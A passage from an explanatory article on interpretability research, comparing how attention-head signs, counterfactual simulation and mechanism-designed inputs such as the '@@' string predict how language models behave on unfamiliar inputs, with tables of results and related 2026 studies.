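The last string has two opening and two closing brackets, but its second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. The familiar data contained only strings for which the rules give the same answer, so a perfect score on that data doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

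The researchers trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the starting weights and the order of the training strings. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 new strings of the `())(` kind, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects, 66 models accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, including three that rejected them all. Changing only a random seed altered accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

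Another 18 models accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a model's behaviour on new inputs can depend on a mechanism that has no visible effect on familiar ones.

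A second experiment used 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. Given *The cat does see the dogs that do bark*, a model should move *does* to the front. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in *The cat who doesn't purr does sleep*, where the question should begin with *does* but the first auxiliary is *doesn't*. All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they too split between the two rules on new ones.

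### A sign of the nesting rule

The bracket models give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends from that marker. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Here is an example with invented attention weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
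| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention from the end marker | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.2 separates the violation at position 3 from all the other positions, so this head tracks violations in this string. A head that gave violations less attention than every other position would also count as tracking them. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

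They then predicted which rule a model would follow on new strings from whether it had a hierarchical head on familiar ones. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most new strings. Of all the models in this group that followed nesting on most new strings, 68% had a head that met the definition and the rest had none.

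The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because only 2% of the two-layer models leaned clearly towards counting. A better measure is AUROC, also written AUC-ROC. Here it is the chance that a predictor ranks a random model that follows nesting above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, however many models follow nesting. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on models that they had held out:

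| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For randomly held-out models, training settings predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than internals did. The right-hand column is the fairer test of internals because each group of held-out models there shares the same depth and weight decay. Training settings were therefore almost no help in distinguishing models within a group, but attention patterns still helped.

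The middle row fits less well with the idea that the prediction works because researchers understand what the heads do. The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to violations, yet together they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Attention patterns clearly contain information about the rule, but a researcher could extract it without knowing what any head does.

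In the question-forming models, Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. Its presence predicted, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, that a model would follow the main-clause rule. About 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without it. The prediction is useful but far from certain, perhaps because some of these heads simply attend to the first auxiliary. On familiar sentences, that is always the main clause's auxiliary, so such a head would pass the same test.

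### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues divide most hierarchical heads into two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise do the reverse. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

To test whether models use these heads to apply the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often on new strings, as expected if these heads help apply it. But models with sign-matching heads followed it *more* often. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule,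 even though these heads partly suppress that behaviour.

Li and colleagues got this result by sorting the heads by their attention on the new strings. When they sorted them by attention on familiar strings, which the main prediction uses, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. The difference may arise because a quarter of the sign-matching heads change their behaviour on new strings and consistently favour violations there. Predicting a rule is therefore still separate from causing it, but the separation is weaker for the heads that made the advance prediction possible.

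In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that predict use of the main-clause rule changed how often the models used it by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads neither support nor suppress the rule measurably.

Ablation on familiar data also gave little indication of what would happen on new data. Forcing attention to be spread evenly lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. The correlation may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were so small, typically around 10 answers in 1,000. Either way, a researcher who concluded that a head was unimportant because ablating it did no harm on familiar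 data could be badly wrong about new inputs.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang and colleagues asked whether a particular answer from a model is correct, rather than which rule the whole model follows. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tasks for which earlier research had proposed a causal model, such as the names task studied in GPT-2 Small. They assume that a model must compute certain intermediate variables to solve a task systematically, and that an answer is less trustworthy when the relevant variable is missing.

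In **counterfactual simulation**, they check for the variable by transplanting it:

1. Using distributed alignment search on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the subspace that holds the variable. In the names task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its state that lies in this subspace.
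3. Patch that part into the model's runs on $k$ familiar prompts.
4. For each familiar prompt, use the causal model to work out which answer should follow if the variable now has the new prompt's value.
5. Score the new prompt by the share of the $k$ runs in which the patched model gives the expected answer. This is interchange intervention accuracy with the new prompt as the only source.

Suppose the new prompt mentions Anna and Tom, Tom gives someone a ring, and the model answers *Anna*, the name mentioned first. A familiar prompt mentions Peter and Sue, and Peter gives something away, so the normal answer is *Sue*. If the state from the new prompt contains "first", patching it into the familiar prompt should change the answer to *Peter*. If the answer changes this way in 18 of 20 familiar prompts, the score is 0.9, and the answer *Anna* is probably correct. A low score suggests that the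 model reached *Anna* in some other way.

**Value probing** avoids the extra runs:

1. Find the subspace as before.
2. Train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to tell the variable's values apart, such as "first" and "second".
3. Apply it to the new prompt and use the probability of the likeliest value as the score.

Value probing treats a state that falls between the two values, or far from both, as a warning of a mistake. But a model could represent "first" very clearly when the right value is "second", and value probing would rate that answer highly. Counterfactual simulation misses the same kind of mistake if the expected value comes from the model's own answer. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the prompt, which avoids this, but then whoever runs the test must already know how to solve the problem.

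They tested both methods on five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once | Place of that name |
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies between two others | Whether it passes each of the two limits |
| RAVEL | Complete a city's country | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Position of the chosen option |
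| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to identify passages from *Harry Potter* | Whether to refuse |

For each task, they also made two kinds of unfamiliar prompt that leave the problem unchanged but lower the model's accuracy. Only IOI, the names task, is directly about repetition.

### Where knowing the cause helps

On unfamiliar prompts, counterfactual simulation improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the best earlier method for each kind of prompt. AUC-ROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. The earlier methods were the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations chosen without causal evidence.

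| Task | Change to the prompt | Best earlier method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag | Different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL | Template in another language | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL | Example cities all from one country | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | Extra, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded request | 0.74 | 0.77 |
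| UnlearnHP | Longer passage | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The gain is largest for IOI and PriceTag, the tasks whose mechanisms researchers understand best. It is small for MMLU, which mixes subjects such as algebra and international law, so the only shared mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was choosing among lettered options. On longer *Harry Potter* passages, the model's confidence was the better predictor. Value probing was inconsistent, beating the earlier methods on PriceTag with a different currency sign (0.78) but falling below the model's confidence on IOI with Chinese names (0.61).

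Simulation had no such advantage on familiar prompts, where an earlier method did better on three of the five tasks. But the earlier methods deteriorated more on unfamiliar prompts. A probe at the last token of the PriceTag prompt scored 0.96 on familiar prompts but only 0.63 when the currency sign changed. On RAVEL, the researchers varied how unfamiliar the prompt was by taking the example cities from different countries. Cities in Vietnam hardly affected the model's accuracy, and its confidence predicted correct answers as well as simulation did (0.93 for both). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored at most 0.74 while simulation stayed at 0.93.

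Huang and colleagues conclude that features which play a causal role are the most robust predictors. Most of their results support this, but some of the advantage seems to come from the simulation itself rather than from using the causal variable. An ordinary correctness probe trained on the causal variable scored 0.69 on PriceTag with the different currency sign, compared with 0.86 for simulation. On a reworded version of IOI, the same kind of probe scored 0.67, while a probe on activations *outside* the causal variable scored 0.75.

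The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs $k$ extra runs for every answer. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. That doesn't affect AUC-ROC, but a model that is right 96% of the time makes so few mistakes that many of the answers the method flags as suspicious would be correct.

### A misleading text designed from the mechanism

Both studies measure how well behaviour can be predicted on average over many cases. Gurnee and colleagues instead used their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks to design a particular input on which the model should fail.

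Some character-counting heads normally attend from one line break back to the previous one. In a wider range of texts, the researchers found that these heads sometimes attend to the string `@@` instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes made to a file, and there it makes sense to start counting the characters in a line after the marker. In ordinary prose, attending to `@@` should make the model miscount.

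The researchers tested this on a text in which the next word, *aluminum*, was too long for the current line. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting `@@` earlier in the text without changing the length of the line disrupted this prediction, and the heads did attend to the inserted string. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model which of two texts was shorter. The model seemed to measure from the `@@`, because it chose the other text as shorter if the part after the `@@` was longer than that text.

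To test whether any odd string in the middle of a sentence would have this effect, the researchers inserted 180 other pairs of characters at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. Half of the pairs repeated a single character, as `@@` does, but the repetition made no clear difference. The few pairs that lowered the probability sharply mostly come from computer code, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to lower the probability more.

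The researchers had a reason to try `@@` before they saw the result, and that reason also explains why other code symbols are harmful and most pairs are not. This is better evidence of understanding than an explanation of a failure already noticed. Someone could still have found `@@` by trying strings at random, since several of the 180 pairs also worked, and the test of those pairs used only one text and one model.

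### Whether prediction needs causes

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict what it will do. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers may stop doing so when the inputs change, as the last-token probe did on PriceTag. Li and colleagues reply to this general view by appealing to instrumentalism, the position in philosophy of science that a theory should predict observations, whether or not the things it describes are real. Geneticists can find that red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers without knowing how a gene produces both. Similarly, a hierarchical head may be a trace left by the nesting rule even if the model doesn't use that head to apply the rule.

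The results of both studies count against a strict version of either position. The question-forming heads predicted behaviour without causing it, so a causal role isn't necessary for prediction. It isn't sufficient either, since Huang and colleagues found subspaces in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes the variables in those subspaces whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

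A causal experiment on familiar data can leave the same ambiguity as a perfect score. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron makes the model use masculine words in Spanish. Ablating the neuron would confirm that it matters but wouldn't show whether it responds to doctors or to men, and the two interpretations predict different translations for a female doctor. They think many causal claims about features similarly fail to hold when the data changes.

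The more practical difference is what each approach requires. Li and colleagues could trust hierarchical heads as a sign because they had 270 models and had seen how each treated the new strings. Nobody has hundreds of comparable versions of a large commercial model. Even among the bracket models, AUC-ROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 on held-out training settings. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they also needed a correct account of how it solves the task, and their advantage shrank where that account was incomplete. The causal approach therefore seems better for a single deployed model and a well-understood task. Where no such account exists, researchers may have only signs to use, and they need to test them on the kind of input that matters.

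The `@@` text combines the two. Gurnee and colleagues had causal evidence that the character count affects line breaks, but they got the idea for `@@` by watching where attention heads attend in other texts.

### Tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 give further reasons to be careful when predicting behaviour from signs inside a model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested whether information about an answer's correctness carries over from one language model to another. In 78 of 91 pairs of models, this information predicted correctness better than always guessing the more common outcome, but the average gain was only 3.2 percentage points. Removing the information changed just 1.5% of predictions, so it is a weak sign and, like the question-forming heads, has little causal role.

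A highly selective feature may also affect a model's behaviour less than a less selective one. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared ten sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular names. The three most selective had the smallest effects when ablated, and across all ten, selectivity and causal effect had a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation of that size could well be due to chance. But the result suggests that choosing the most selective features, a natural way to look for a "repetition" feature, may be a poor way to find those that affect behaviour.

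Researchers should also check whether the model's output contains the same information before crediting its internals with predicting behaviour. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every question about whether something was valid. Its answers were useless, but its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when "yes" was right. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without a probe. A badly placed threshold can't explain the advantage that Huang and colleagues found, because AUC-ROC depends only on how a method ranks the answers. But it could explain many simpler claims that models contain information their answers don't show.

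Behaviour alone can sometimes predict behaviour in new settings too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believe from the probabilities they state, then used those beliefs to predict their decisions. The predictions generalised better for more capable models when the problem was framed in ways not used for fitting. If this trend continues, predictions from internals will need to improve on a stronger behavioural baseline in larger models.

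*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to a model that judges whether a program is correct. It patches the model's state for each program into 16 fixed examples and measures how far this shifts the model's verdicts towards "yes". The study distinguishes whether the program is correct from whether the model's verdict on it is correct. A subspace can fully control the verdict even if the verdict is often wrong.

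The most demanding test is a competition still under way, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. They may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities. The main track uses leading models from an earlier mathematics competition, and a separate track uses only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

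In the organisers' first trials, on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe on the last token of the problem was correct at most 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points, and neither method uses a causal account of how the model solves the problem. The organisers plan to publish the final results in December 2026.
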